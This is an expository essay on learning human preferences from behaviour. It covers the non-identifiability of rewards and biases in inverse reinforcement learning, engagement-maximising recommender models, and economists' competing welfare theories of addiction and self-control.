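The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one in which these extra instructions are short. The result would be false in a language that used the single character 0 for the intended pair and a million characters for every other pair. Which languages count as reasonable is an open problem, but in ordinary ones, searching for the largest reward takes only a loop and a comparison.

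Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the intended pair is much more complicated than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments. First, the intended pair has to contain exact facts about bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and a full account of the planner would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions, so any particular judgement contains information that the behaviour doesn't. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

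These arguments are weaker than the proof. They show that the intended pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If the shortest description of the smoker's behaviour uses her wants and her cravings, then the intended pair is the simplest explanation, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they have to be built from it. Physics has the same problem in principle. A "law" that lists every event in the history of the universe fits the data perfectly, but most physicists still trust simplicity as a guide to choosing theories.

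The objection counters the conjecture but doesn't resolve the problem of the flipped signs. Suppose the intended pair is the shortest, and the minus signs in the flipped pair add ten bits. The learner then starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the intended pair. If they add three bits, the odds are 8 to 1. These odds never change, because both pairs predict every cigarette she smokes and every statement she makes equally well. The learner's confidence that she doesn't hate everything she seems to love would therefore depend on how many bits the minus signs add.

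### What a designer could add

A different measure of simplicity, one that penalises running time, might exclude the program that rewards the smoker for copying her own policy. That program is short but slow, because it computes what she would do once for every action it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the penalty doesn't exclude the fixed-rule smoker, because simulating her takes no longer than running the policy itself. The other two also survive if the planner can read the reward function's code, because it can then detect that the reward is computed from her policy and skip the repeated computation.

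Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex does not help either. A model can meet this requirement by describing a woman as following a fixed rule on weekdays and rationally maximising a made-up reward at weekends. Limiting the complexity of only one component also fails, because each degenerate planner-reward pair has one trivial component.

A prior with more psychology in it does select a sensible answer. Shah and colleagues' second learner did far better when it started from a rational planner, which kept it away from the anti-rational one. But the designers chose that starting point, which is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that some such assumption has to come from outside the behaviour. We can't get it from evolution by treating biases as good solutions for a mind with limited computing power in ancestral environments, because that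 would require human goals to be roughly the same as what evolution optimises for, and they aren't.

Data on the brain look more promising than behaviour alone, because two people with the same policy can compute it differently. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice. She has a full house that only four tens can beat, Bob is betting very confidently, and she decides to call. She may want money and have concluded from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to attract Bob, have inferred from his confidence that he does have them, and call so that he can win big and feel flattered. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

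Someone who could read Alice's program might be able to tell. In one version it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But reading the program helps only if the part labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and neurons aren't labelled. Steven Byrnes raised this with Armstrong in a comment on the Alignment Forum. He guessed that even a perfect model of the brain would be useless without a function that takes a snapshot of it and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong has since looked for that function in people's own mental models.

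Yet people routinely distinguish wants from mistakes. When a friend lights a cigarette an hour after swearing off smoking, they agree that she has slipped. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A designer could try to copy those assumptions into the machine, for instance by training it on people's verdicts about one another. This seems the most practical of the replies, and Evans and colleagues' experiments suggest that people agree enough for their verdicts to be useful in easy cases. The designer would still need to tell the machine to treat the verdicts as evidence about wants and, where cultures disagree about what counts as a mistake, whose verdicts to use.

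### When the learner already knows the bias

Skalse and Abate show that even when the learner has the correct model of the planner, the wants of people who discount hyperbolically, or in any other non-exponential way, can remain too uncertain to act on.

In their example, a woman joins a gym (utility −1) but then won't exercise (−16), though exercising would bring a later benefit (30). A second woman, not in their paper, likes owning a membership card. The card is worth 1 to her, exercising −1, and the later benefit 0. Both women are naive and have $k = 1$, and the learner knows this.

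| | Wants to be fit | Likes the card |
|---|---|---|
| Value of joining, before she joins | $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ | $1$ |
| Value of exercising, once she has joined | $-16 + 30/2 = -1$ | $-1$ |
| Total if she exercises, without discounting | $13$ | $0$ |
| Total if she joins and goes home, without discounting | $-1$ | $1$ |

Going home at either point is worth 0 from then on. So at each choice the difference in value between the options is the same for both women, and they behave identically. Even if both act noisily, they make random errors equally often. But a machine designed to correct for their impatience should push the first woman to exercise and leave the second one alone.

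A learner must assume that a woman doesn't want a gym membership for its own sake before it can treat the purchase on her bank statement as evidence that she planned to exercise. The assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from the data.

Skalse and Abate characterise the ambiguity exactly. For a naive agent with Boltzmann noise, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if

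$$Q_2(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value that she sees in taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\Phi$ can be any function of the situation. Behaviour reveals how much better one option looks to her than another, but not how good the situation is. A matching result holds for sophisticated agents. When a person discounts exponentially and the machine uses her discount rate, the corresponding ambiguity never changes which course of action is best. The trouble starts when the machine wants to replace her discounting with something more patient, which is the whole point of correcting for the bias.

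They also prove that the same problem arises beyond the gym example. In nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but makes a different policy optimal under exponential discounting. Even infinite data on behaviour can't distinguish the two reward functions. The theorem's only exception is when the exponential discounter gives the next step exactly the same weight as the person does.

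Still, this ambiguity is milder than the one about planners, because the theorem concerns behaviour in a single environment. The learner could offer both women membership of a gym that closes tomorrow, and only the one who likes the card would buy it. It could also ask them whether they plan to exercise, since only one of them does.

### A user with two selves

Recommender systems shape the behaviour they learn from as well as observing it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertisements, after which a system may conclude from people's purchases that they love the product. The purchases fit both a rational buyer who has a new want and a buyer whose wants are unchanged but were overridden by the advertisement.

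*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) analyses what happens when a well-meaning platform mistakes what users do for what they want. It compares the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, although the guests were hoping he would take it away.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user looks at a feed one item at a time, and two selves share control. The reflective self gets an average value $v$ from each item while she is still interested, and after each item she stays interested with probability $q$. For every item, she also gives up $W$, the value of what she could have been doing instead. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability $p$ the item appeals to him and he moves on to the next before the reflective self can intervene. They call $p$ the *moreishness* of the content.

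A visit therefore has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v - W$ from each. After that she wants to leave, but the impulsive self keeps her there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of these costs her $W$. Her expected utility $S$ and the expected length $T$ of the visit are

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

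If the expected utility is negative, she doesn't visit at all.

Suppose $W = 1$ and $v = 3$. One user has $q = 1/2$ and $p = 0.8$. She wants two items but looks at six, so her utility is $4 - 4 = 0$. Another user has $q = 5/6$ and $p = 0$. She also looks at six items but wants all of them, so her utility is 12. A platform that measures engagement by average session length can't distinguish these users.

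With the full record of session lengths, it could tell these two users apart, because the second user's sessions vary more in length. But $p$ and $q$ affect session length in the same way, so swapping them leaves the entire distribution unchanged. If the first user had $q = 0.8$ and $p = 1/2$, every statistic about her session lengths would be the same, and her utility would be 9. The value $v$ affects only whether she visits, not how long she stays.

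Now suppose the platform experiments with its content. It can't observe utility, so it keeps whatever changes lengthen the sessions. Suppose also that it can change only moreishness, starting from $q = 1/2$ and $p = 0$.

| Moreishness $p$ | Session length | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. More moreish content lengthens her visits, and she keeps coming until a visit is worth nothing to her, so the platform makes its content moreish enough to reach that point. If the content becomes any more moreish, she quits abruptly. The platform's operators will find this baffling, because their engagement figures had been improving until then.

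The limit of zero holds only if the reflective self is sophisticated. A naive user, who expects to leave as soon as she has had enough, would visit whenever $v$ exceeds $W$, and the platform could push her utility far below zero.

Moreish content isn't always bad for the user. If it is also more valuable, for example with $v = 3 + p$, her utility rises from 4 to about 4.2 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.3. Her utility then falls, but the platform keeps raising $p$ to 0.85, where her visits last nearly eight items and give her zero utility. Engagement can be a misleading measure of utility even without the impulsive self. With $p = 0$, a user who gets a value of 3 per item and wants two items has a utility of 4. If the platform replaces these with padded videos worth 1.5 each, and she needs six of them to find out what she came for, she stays three times as long and her utility falls to 3.

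All these utilities belong to the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues say they treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's "actual" ones, but they don't argue that this is correct. Someone who treated the impulsive self's preferences as the actual ones could keep every equation about behaviour and reach the opposite conclusion about which user is better off. Four in five items in the first user's feed appeal to the impulsive self, and none in the second user's feed do, so the first user would be better off, and the reflective self's decision to quit the platform would be a mistake. Session logs couldn't show which view is right, because both views predict the same behaviour.

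### What other data can tell a platform

If we assume that the reflective self is the real one, the platform can learn more by collecting other data, such as the satisfaction surveys many platforms already run. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people are happier after longer sessions. For the user with $q = 1/2$ and $p = 0.8$, the average value of a session peaks at two items and falls to about −2.3 by ten items. For the user with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 1/2$, it keeps rising, to about 15 at ten items. So a survey can distinguish two users whose session lengths have the same distribution, provided that the reflective self fills it in.

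The platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. The first user wanted two items and saw six, which implies $p = 0.8$. But the platform shouldn't try to minimise the time people regret spending, because that time is also zero for someone who never visits.

The platform can count how many people visit without asking them anything. With $v = 3$ and $q = 1/2$ as before, suppose that users differ in the value $W$ of their time. At $p = 0.5$, everyone with $W$ up to 2 visits, but at $p = 0.8$, only those with $W$ up to 1 do. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore doubles session length from three items to six, but users with $W$ between 1 and 2 stop visiting. If the platform averages only over its remaining visitors, it will see the longer sessions as an improvement and miss the users who left. Using visitor counts to detect this loss assumes that the reflective self decides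 whether to visit, which is less plausible for an app that sends notifications than for a cinema.

Suggested breaks are another test. Suppose the platform replaces a quarter of the feed, at random, with breaks that take as long as a video, have no value, and never satisfy or tempt anyone. The contented user with $q = 5/6$ still watches six videos on average. The first user, who had been watching six, now watches about three, and her utility rises from 0 to about 1.8. If many people leave at the first break, the content had probably been tempting them to stay. The designer has to assume that the break returns control to the user's reflective self and doesn't just annoy the user. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences rely on the designer's intuitions about what a feature does and can't come from the data alone.

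Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, infer utility from how likely people are to come back, instead of from likes or watch time. They use a Hawkes process, in which each past interaction raises the rate of later visits for a while. In their model, impulsive and reflective processes both contribute to that rate, but only content that was useful to the person has a lasting effect. Someone who reopens the app after ten minutes may be acting on impulse, but the model attributes a return weeks later to utility.

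*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) makes the related assumption that a person's rate of engagement rises when her utility exceeds a threshold and falls otherwise. It also models her level of interest, which long use depletes, because without this limit good recommendations would make engagement grow forever.

Return visits are probably a better signal than watch time for someone who gets lost in a feed once a month and regrets it. They fail for a smoker who has returned to the same tobacconist every day for thirty years. Kleinberg and colleagues note that moreishness leaves out a central feature of addiction, which is that past consumption changes how a person feels with and without the next dose. After that change, impulse can keep the smoker coming back for as long as a real benefit would, and a learner that infers utility from lasting return will assign cigarettes a high utility for her.

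## How economists judge welfare when a person's choices conflict

A woman who has bought cigarettes for thirty years may be enjoying them or repeating a mistake, and economists have defended both views. They judge a tax or a ban by whether people end up with what they prefer, so they need to know which view is right, as does anyone who could take her cigarettes away.

Suppose a smoker lighting a cigarette expects 5 units of pleasure from it and 4.2 units of later harm, for a net gain of 0.8. Three theories of addiction are consistent with this calculation, but they disagree about whether either estimate is wrong.

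### Rational addiction: neither number is wrong

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) models a smoker who follows a consistent plan to maximise her utility over her whole life. Her past smoking forms a stock that fades if she stops. A larger stock makes the same amount of smoking less satisfying, but it also makes her want the next cigarette more. She knows all this, so the full price she considers includes future damage to her health and earnings as well as what she pays for the packet. She becomes addicted if the stock raises her desire to smoke faster than it raises this full price.

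Becker and Murphy cite, as evidence that smokers look ahead, an estimate that cigarette consumption per head was down 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. They answer the complaint that real addicts are miserable by arguing that people often become addicted because an event such as divorce has made them unhappy, and that they would be "even more unhappy" without the drug. They compare a smoker who says she wants to quit but can't to a single person who says he wants to marry but can't. In their view, both will make the change once they find a way to do it whose long-term benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term costs.

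On this theory, a helper should leave her cigarettes where they are, and her later gratitude wouldn't prove that hiding them was right. The model can have a threshold, so that her best plan is to go on smoking if her stock of past smoking is above it and to stop if it is below. Becker and Murphy use the threshold to explain how temporary stress, such as military service in Vietnam, can leave a rational person permanently addicted. Similarly, if a helper hid her cigarettes for a year, her stock might fall below the threshold, and she would have no wish to start again. She could then be content as a non-smoker but still worse off overall, by her own original judgment, because of how much she suffered during the year of withdrawal.

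### Time inconsistency: the cost is too low

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), keep Becker and Murphy's account of the stock but change how the smoker discounts. Their smoker uses *quasi-hyperbolic* or *beta-delta* discounting, in which utility at time $t$ is

$$U_t + \beta \sum_{i \ge 1} \delta^i\, U_{t+i}$$

Here $\delta$ is an exponential discount factor. The factor $\beta$ reduces the weight of everything in the future and is unrelated to the noise parameter in the Boltzmann formula. This form of discounting is a simpler variant of the hyperbolic discounting in Evans and colleagues' learner.

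If $\delta = 1$, $\beta = 0.7$ and the cigarette's later harm is 6, she counts that harm as only $0.7 \times 6 = 4.2$ when she lights up, so smoking today is worth $5 - 4.2 = 0.8$ to her. Today she values tomorrow's cigarette at $0.7 \times (5 - 6) = -0.7$, so she smokes today and plans to stop tomorrow.

Gruber and Köszegi judge her welfare by setting $\beta$ to 1, which economists call the *long-run criterion*. Each cigarette is then worth $5 - 6 = -1$, and a tax of 1.8 would bring her own valuation down to $-1$ too. They defend the criterion by noting that she would vote on these preferences if she voted today on a tax starting tomorrow. From today's viewpoint, $\beta$ reduces tomorrow's pleasure and the later harm by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect her vote.

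Their estimate for real cigarettes starts from lost life expectancy, which they value at \$30.45 a pack. With $\beta = 0.9$ per month, which they consider a modest bias, the simple rule above gives a tax of about \$3. A sophisticated smoker needs a lower tax, because she already holds back to influence what she does later. Her tax ranges from \$0.33 to \$2.89, depending on how quickly the stock fades and how strongly it drives her smoking. They rule out the lowest figure because it implies that smokers adjust to tax changes more slowly than they actually do, and settle on a lower bound of roughly a dollar. They expect the right tax for naive smokers to be higher.

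Gruber and Köszegi tested whether smokers look ahead. They studied how smoking changed after US states enacted tax rises but before the rises took effect, using monthly data on mothers' smoking from about four million birth records a year. Smoking fell in that period, which rules out models in which smokers ignore the future. But the fall fits both Becker and Murphy's model and Gruber and Köszegi's own, and the estimate was only 2.3 times its standard error, too imprecise to show the shape of smokers' discounting.

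They rely on less direct evidence for the bias. Of American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they wouldn't be smoking five years later, but only 31% of those had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, those who had expected to stop were slightly more likely to be smoking five years later (74%) than those who hadn't (72%). This is good evidence that young smokers mispredict their behaviour, but weaker evidence for beta-delta discounting, since someone with consistent preferences could also underestimate how hard it is to quit.

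### Cue-triggered mistakes: the pleasure is too high

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), Bernheim and Rangel start from three premises: drug use among addicts is frequently a mistake, experience with the drug sensitises people to cues in their surroundings that trigger the mistake, and addicts understand this and try to manage it. In *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), they say that addicts' consumption is sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake of this kind.

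Suppose an ashtray on the table makes the smoker expect 5 units of pleasure from a cigarette that will give her only 3. Even with costs of 4.2, smoking it would leave her 1.2 units worse off. A cigarette she chose with no ashtray in sight could still be worth smoking.

| | What happens when she lights up | Value of the cigarette | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Murphy | She calculates correctly | $+0.8$ | Leave her cigarettes alone |
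| Gruber and Köszegi | She gives later costs too little weight | $-1$ | Get her to smoke less, for example with a tax |
| Bernheim and Rangel | A cue inflates the pleasure she expects | $-1.2$ | Keep cigarettes or cues away from her at the risky moments, and respect her other choices |

### A ranking that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel later proposed a way to judge welfare without first deciding which theory of behaviour is true. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), they describe each choice by a set of options $X$ and a condition $f$. The condition is something that may affect what the person picks but that an outsider judging her welfare wouldn't count, such as which option is the default. Write $C(X,f)$ for the options she is willing to pick, and $G$ for the *welfare-relevant domain*, the set of situations in which her choices count as guidance. Then $x$ is unambiguously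 better than $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if

$$y \notin C(X,f) \quad \text{for every } (X,f) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

In words, she never picks $y$ when she could have had $x$.

A smoker might light up whenever there is an ashtray on the table and decline whenever there isn't. She sometimes chooses each option, so $P^*$ doesn't rank them, and a helper has no grounds for taking the cigarettes away or supplying more. The criterion can still rank other options. If she never buys the more expensive of two identical packs, it ranks the cheaper one as better for her.

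We can measure the gap in money. Suppose she would pay up to £3 to smoke when she sees the ashtray, and up to £1 not to smoke when she doesn't. A helper who takes her cigarette and gives her £4 makes her unambiguously better off, since she would accept that trade in either condition. A helper who takes the cigarette and charges her £2 makes her unambiguously worse off. The criterion doesn't settle the cases between paying her £3 and charging her £1. This range would shrink if the ashtray had less effect on her, and Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their criterion approaches the standard one as inconsistencies become small.

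$P^*$ cannot contain a cycle, however erratic her choices are, provided that $G$ includes a choice among all the options in the cycle. Suppose $x$ beat $y$, $y$ beat $z$ and $z$ beat $x$. She would have to pick one when offered all three, but she never picks an option when the one that beats it is available.

Bernheim and Rangel also show that no rule can rank more pairs than $P^*$ without overruling some of her choices. Suppose another rule ranks $x$ above $y$ and never ranks an available option above the one she picks. Then she never picks $y$ when $x$ is available, so $P^*$ already ranks $x$ above $y$. To judge which option is better for the ashtray smoker, someone has to decide that some of her choices don't count.

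### Which choices to leave out

If we remove from $G$ the choices she makes near ashtrays, abstaining is unambiguously better and the helper can take the cigarettes. But the formula works equally well if we remove her other choices instead, and then smoking is better.

One could also deny that her choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the outcome, so someone who eats when hungry and declines when full is consistent. A craving may be like hunger. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the condition would stay the same if someone else made the decision for her. Her craving would, which suggests that it is part of the outcome. But her distorted forecast of the pleasure would no longer matter, because the other person would make the forecast. An ashtray can cause both the craving and the distorted forecast, so the test doesn't settle her case. Bernheim and Rangel accept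 that analysts may disagree about what counts as part of the outcome, and they see it as an advantage that their framework shows where the disagreement lies.

Bernheim and Rangel argue against resolving the conflict by asking the smoker which of her choices should count, and their reasons also apply to using second-order preferences to break the tie. Choosing between her choices is itself a choice, made under its own conditions. If she makes it calmly in advance, she makes it from the same viewpoint as her calm decision not to smoke, so it isn't a neutral way to decide between that decision and the one she makes in the moment. Adding it to $G$ can only leave more options unranked, unless we also let it exclude other choices. Justifying that exclusion by a further choice starts a regress. Their argument leaves open whether her second-order preferences should have priority, but it shows that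 giving them priority is a normative assumption, which her choices can't supply.

Their preferred reason for excluding a choice is that the person misunderstood the options. They imagine someone who picks $x$ when he hears the alternatives described and $y$ when he has to read part of the description. If the room was dark when he read it, we should trust the choice of $x$. Similarly, when American visitors to Britain step in front of cars because they looked only to the left, we don't conclude that they wanted to be hit. On this account, a *mistake* is a choice made in a suspect situation like these and contradicted by choices made in situations that aren't suspect.

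The evidence on addiction comes from neuroscience. Bernheim and Rangel argue that part of the brain's forecasting system learns which cues go with which rewards, and that repeated drug use makes it malfunction when those cues appear. They would therefore ignore choices made near the cues. Their argument uses evidence beyond behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires, but it still needs a standard for what counts as a malfunction. The case for ignoring these choices would be strong if smokers who saw the cues consistently expected more pleasure than they got. But if seeing the ashtray makes the cigarette as enjoyable as the smoker expects, it is hard to see what she has got wrong. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude her choice even if the forecasting system also affects how much she enjoys smoking, and I think a critic could reasonably object to that.

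Other grounds for deciding which of her conflicting choices to count look worse. Going by what she usually does would favour smoking if every table she sits at has an ashtray. Keeping only consistent choices doesn't help either, because her choices near ashtrays are consistent with each other, and so are her choices elsewhere. When nearly every choice is suspect, as in severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel would use the choices of similar people whose decision-making still works.

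### Whose side the long-run criterion takes

A beta-delta smoker raises the same problem, except that her choice depends on when she makes it instead of on the ashtray. Bernheim and Rangel describe two positions, both compatible with her choices. One is to trust the decision she makes in advance, because distance protects it from lapses of self-control. The other is to trust the decision she makes in the moment, because people properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them.

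Counting all of her choices makes $P^*$ extremely conservative. Bernheim and Rangel prove that it ranks one plan above another only if the first is still better when its later payoffs are discounted by $\beta\delta$ every period, while the rival's are discounted by $\beta$ only once. With $\beta = 0.9$ per month and $\delta = 1$, a benefit of the first plan counts for 28% of its value if it is a year away, and about three millionths if it is ten years away. The discounting is this steep because someone could offer her a series of decisions that led her, step by step, to the rival plan. The criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for saving for retirement, and smoking is closer to the retirement case because its damage comes much later.

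They get a more precise answer by counting only decisions that settle the whole plan at once. For an ordinary budget, the best plan is then the one she would choose at the beginning. If the first period is short, this is close to the long-run criterion. But the method favours her choice at the beginning partly because nobody can observe what her later selves think about the past.

Suppose a helper takes away one of her cigarettes each day for a week, and all the health costs would have come after the week ended. On the first day, she loses 0.8 from today's cigarette but gains 0.7 from each of the six she won't smoke later, so her present-biased valuation makes her 3.4 better off. She would like an exemption for today, but she prefers the whole policy to none. On the seventh day, she is delighted if she looks only ahead, because the six earlier cigarettes no longer threaten her health. If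 she also counts the pleasures she missed at full value, she is 5.6 worse off. Economists who treat a person as a series of selves usually assume that she doesn't count past pleasures. Bernheim and Rangel point out that nobody can test this assumption, because people can't choose their past consumption.

Gruber and Köszegi partly answer the charge of taking sides. They argue that a small tax makes all of the smoker's selves better off, because each loses very little by smoking slightly less and gains when the others do the same. The size of the best tax still depends on whose preferences count. A government that respected the impatience of the self who is alive when the tax begins would set a lower tax, though they say the difference is small as long as $\delta$ is close to 1 and $\beta$ is well above zero.

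A critic published by the Cato Institute objects on other grounds. He doesn't intend to smoke, and he shares the view of smoking that Gruber and Köszegi attribute to his future self. But he wants to reach that view freely, and he finds it disturbing for a government to tax him into it. Even a perfect argument for the long-run criterion wouldn't meet his objection, because knowing what is good for a person doesn't by itself give anyone permission to impose it.

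### Signs that a choice is misleading

John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian take a more practical approach in *How are preferences revealed?* (2008). They distinguish revealed preferences from *normative preferences*, which represent a person's actual interests. The two are more likely to differ when she chooses passively, the decision is complex, she has little experience of it, third parties are marketing to her, or costs and benefits arrive at different times. Someone who stays with her employer's default pension contribution has told us little about how much she wants to save. A smoker who started at sixteen, after years of seeing advertisements, also chose under conditions in which revealed and normative preferences are more likely to differ.

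Beshears and colleagues also discuss methods for getting closer to normative preferences. Some use other evidence, such as what people report or what they choose when well informed. Others rely only on behaviour, and these work less well for smoking than for the savings decisions used as illustrations. Making people choose actively prevents a default from deciding for them, but a smoker already chooses each time she lights up. Averaging over many people removes individual errors, but not a bias that most smokers share. Studying choices made after long experience makes sense for investment funds, but long experience of cigarettes creates the addiction. Estimating a model with an explicit bias, such as $\beta$, requires data that can identify the bias, and Gruber and Köszegi didn't have such data.

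This approach treats choices as evidence of a person's well-being. Bernheim argues that both inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly face serious conceptual difficulties, and he prefers to define welfare by choice. His definition avoids the question of what a person's real interests are, except when her choices conflict and someone has to decide which ones count.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

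Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt that people have true preferences to find. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), they criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that neither psychology nor philosophy supports this model.

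A man choosing food in a cafeteria illustrates their argument. He takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the display. Even with perfect information and flawless logic, he may still feel more like cake when he sees the cake first. Logic doesn't require him to want the same thing in both arrangements. His choice didn't depend on an error, so removing his errors doesn't leave a stable preference between cake and fruit.

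The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ within* (2016) that economists can correct preferences for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. This seems right, since a doctor who asks what her patient would choose if he understood his test results isn't describing a second person inside him. But the reply helps only where there is a mistake to correct, and theories of addiction differ on whether the smoker is making one. If an ashtray makes her expect 5 units of pleasure and she gets 3, correcting the forecast gives a definite answer, and she abstains. The beta-delta smoker is a harder case. If she is naive, she wrongly expects to stop tomorrow, but correcting that belief makes her sophisticated without making her more patient. A sophisticated smoker may know every fact about smoking and about herself and still give the future a lower weight. Infante and colleagues' objection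 is therefore stronger against the long-run criterion than against the cue-triggered account.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion allows a person's choices to remain in conflict, so it doesn't need an inner agent. Even after they exclude choices based on misunderstanding, some options may remain unranked, probably including the cafeteria customer's lunch options.

Sugden's alternative, set out in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), is to value people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. The helper would leave the cigarettes on the table, and the smoker could take one or not. This suits the man in the cafeteria, who has no complaint about either lunch, but it suits the smoker less well if she has asked the helper to hide the cigarettes.

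## Commitment devices as evidence about second-order preferences

If the smoker pays a helper to hide her cigarettes, the payment is also a choice, and it limits her later choices. Someone who expected to choose well from the full set of options would have no reason to pay for fewer.

Payments like this could distinguish Frankfurt's three addicts, whose dose records may be identical. The unwilling addict would pay for a lock on the medicine cabinet if he foresaw that he would otherwise open it. The willing addict would pay to keep the cabinet open. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires wins, so he has no reason to buy a lock. A learner that observes who buys locks therefore has some evidence about second-order preferences without asking anyone.

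### The value of a shorter menu

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model a person who chooses twice. In the morning she chooses a menu, for example by booking a restaurant, and at lunchtime she chooses a meal from it. A menu $A$ is worth

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

Here $u$ is her *commitment ranking*, how she ranks meals when she can fix her choice in advance, and $v$ measures how tempting each meal is at lunchtime. She eats the meal with the highest $u + v$. The cost of self-control is the $v$ of the most tempting meal on the menu minus the $v$ of the meal she eats.

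Suppose salad has $u = 5$ and $v = 0$, and cake has $u = 3$ and $v = 4$. If both are on the menu, she eats the cake, because 7 is more than 5, and the menu is worth $7 - 4 = 3$. If the cake's $v$ is only 1, she eats the salad, because 5 is more than 4, but resisting the cake reduces the menu's value from 5 to 4.

| Menu | Very tempting cake ($v = 4$) | Mildly tempting cake ($v = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
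| Salad only | 5 | 5 |
| Salad and cake | 3 (she eats the cake) | 4 (she eats the salad) |
| Cake only | 3 | 3 |

A learner that saw only the lunches would infer that a woman who faces the very tempting cake prefers cake. It would correctly infer that a woman who faces the less tempting cake prefers salad, but it would miss her struggle to resist. Their morning choices show that both women want the cake taken off the menu. The woman who would give in would sacrifice up to 2 units to remove it, and the woman who would resist would sacrifice up to 1. These amounts don't measure the strength of the craving, though. With these values of $u$, nobody would sacrifice more than 2 however tempting the cake was, because giving in only means eating a meal worth 3 instead of one worth 5.

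Someone who felt no temptation would value a menu by its best item and would never want to shorten it. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this rule with a weaker one, *Set Betweenness*: if she likes menu $A$ at least as much as menu $B$, then the combined menu is no better than $A$ and no worse than $B$. They prove that her preferences satisfy Set Betweenness and three standard axioms exactly when the formula represents them. Set Betweenness assumes that an option she doesn't choose can only hurt her, and that only the most tempting option matters. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that it could fail if temptations add up, so that five desserts are harder to resist than one. Frankfurt's doctor would probably violate it too. He wants to feel a craving for the drug without acting on it, so a bottle within reach might improve his menu even if he never opens it.

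### Is the payment about a desire or about lunch?

The choice of the woman who would eat the cake can be explained without second-order preferences. In the morning she wants salad for lunch but expects to want cake by lunchtime, so she acts in the morning to stop herself from getting it later. This explanation assumes that she has two conflicting preferences about food, but not that she has an opinion about either preference. Gul and Pesendorfer trace it to the economist Robert Strotz and accept that it predicts the same behaviour as their own model of people who always give in.

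The accounts differ on whether removing the cake benefits her. On Strotz's account, it helps one self at the expense of another, so it can never be a clear improvement. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, her preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime, and she is clearly better off without the cake. Her restaurant bookings can't show which account is right, so a designer who chooses between them makes a normative assumption.

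A woman who pays to have cake taken off the lunch menu gives better evidence of a second-order preference if she would have resisted the cake than if she would have given in. If she would have resisted, she eats salad whether or not there is cake, so she can't be paying for a different lunch. She pays to avoid having to fight a craving, so her preference is about a desire. A designer could look for such preferences by offering to remove options that a person reliably turns down, though the person might still pay as insurance against an unusually weak day.

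None of this answers Bernheim and Rangel's objection that a calm choice made in advance isn't neutral. A payment she makes in the morning shows only how much the view she holds in the morning matters to her at that time.

### Gym members who didn't go

Real purchases are harder to interpret than menus. A flat-fee gym membership looks like a commitment device, because someone who has already paid for the month isn't deterred by a charge for each visit. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of over \$70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than \$17 a visit when a ten-visit pass cost \$10 a visit. Four in five would have saved money by paying per visit for the same number of visits, and they missed an average saving of \$600 over a membership.

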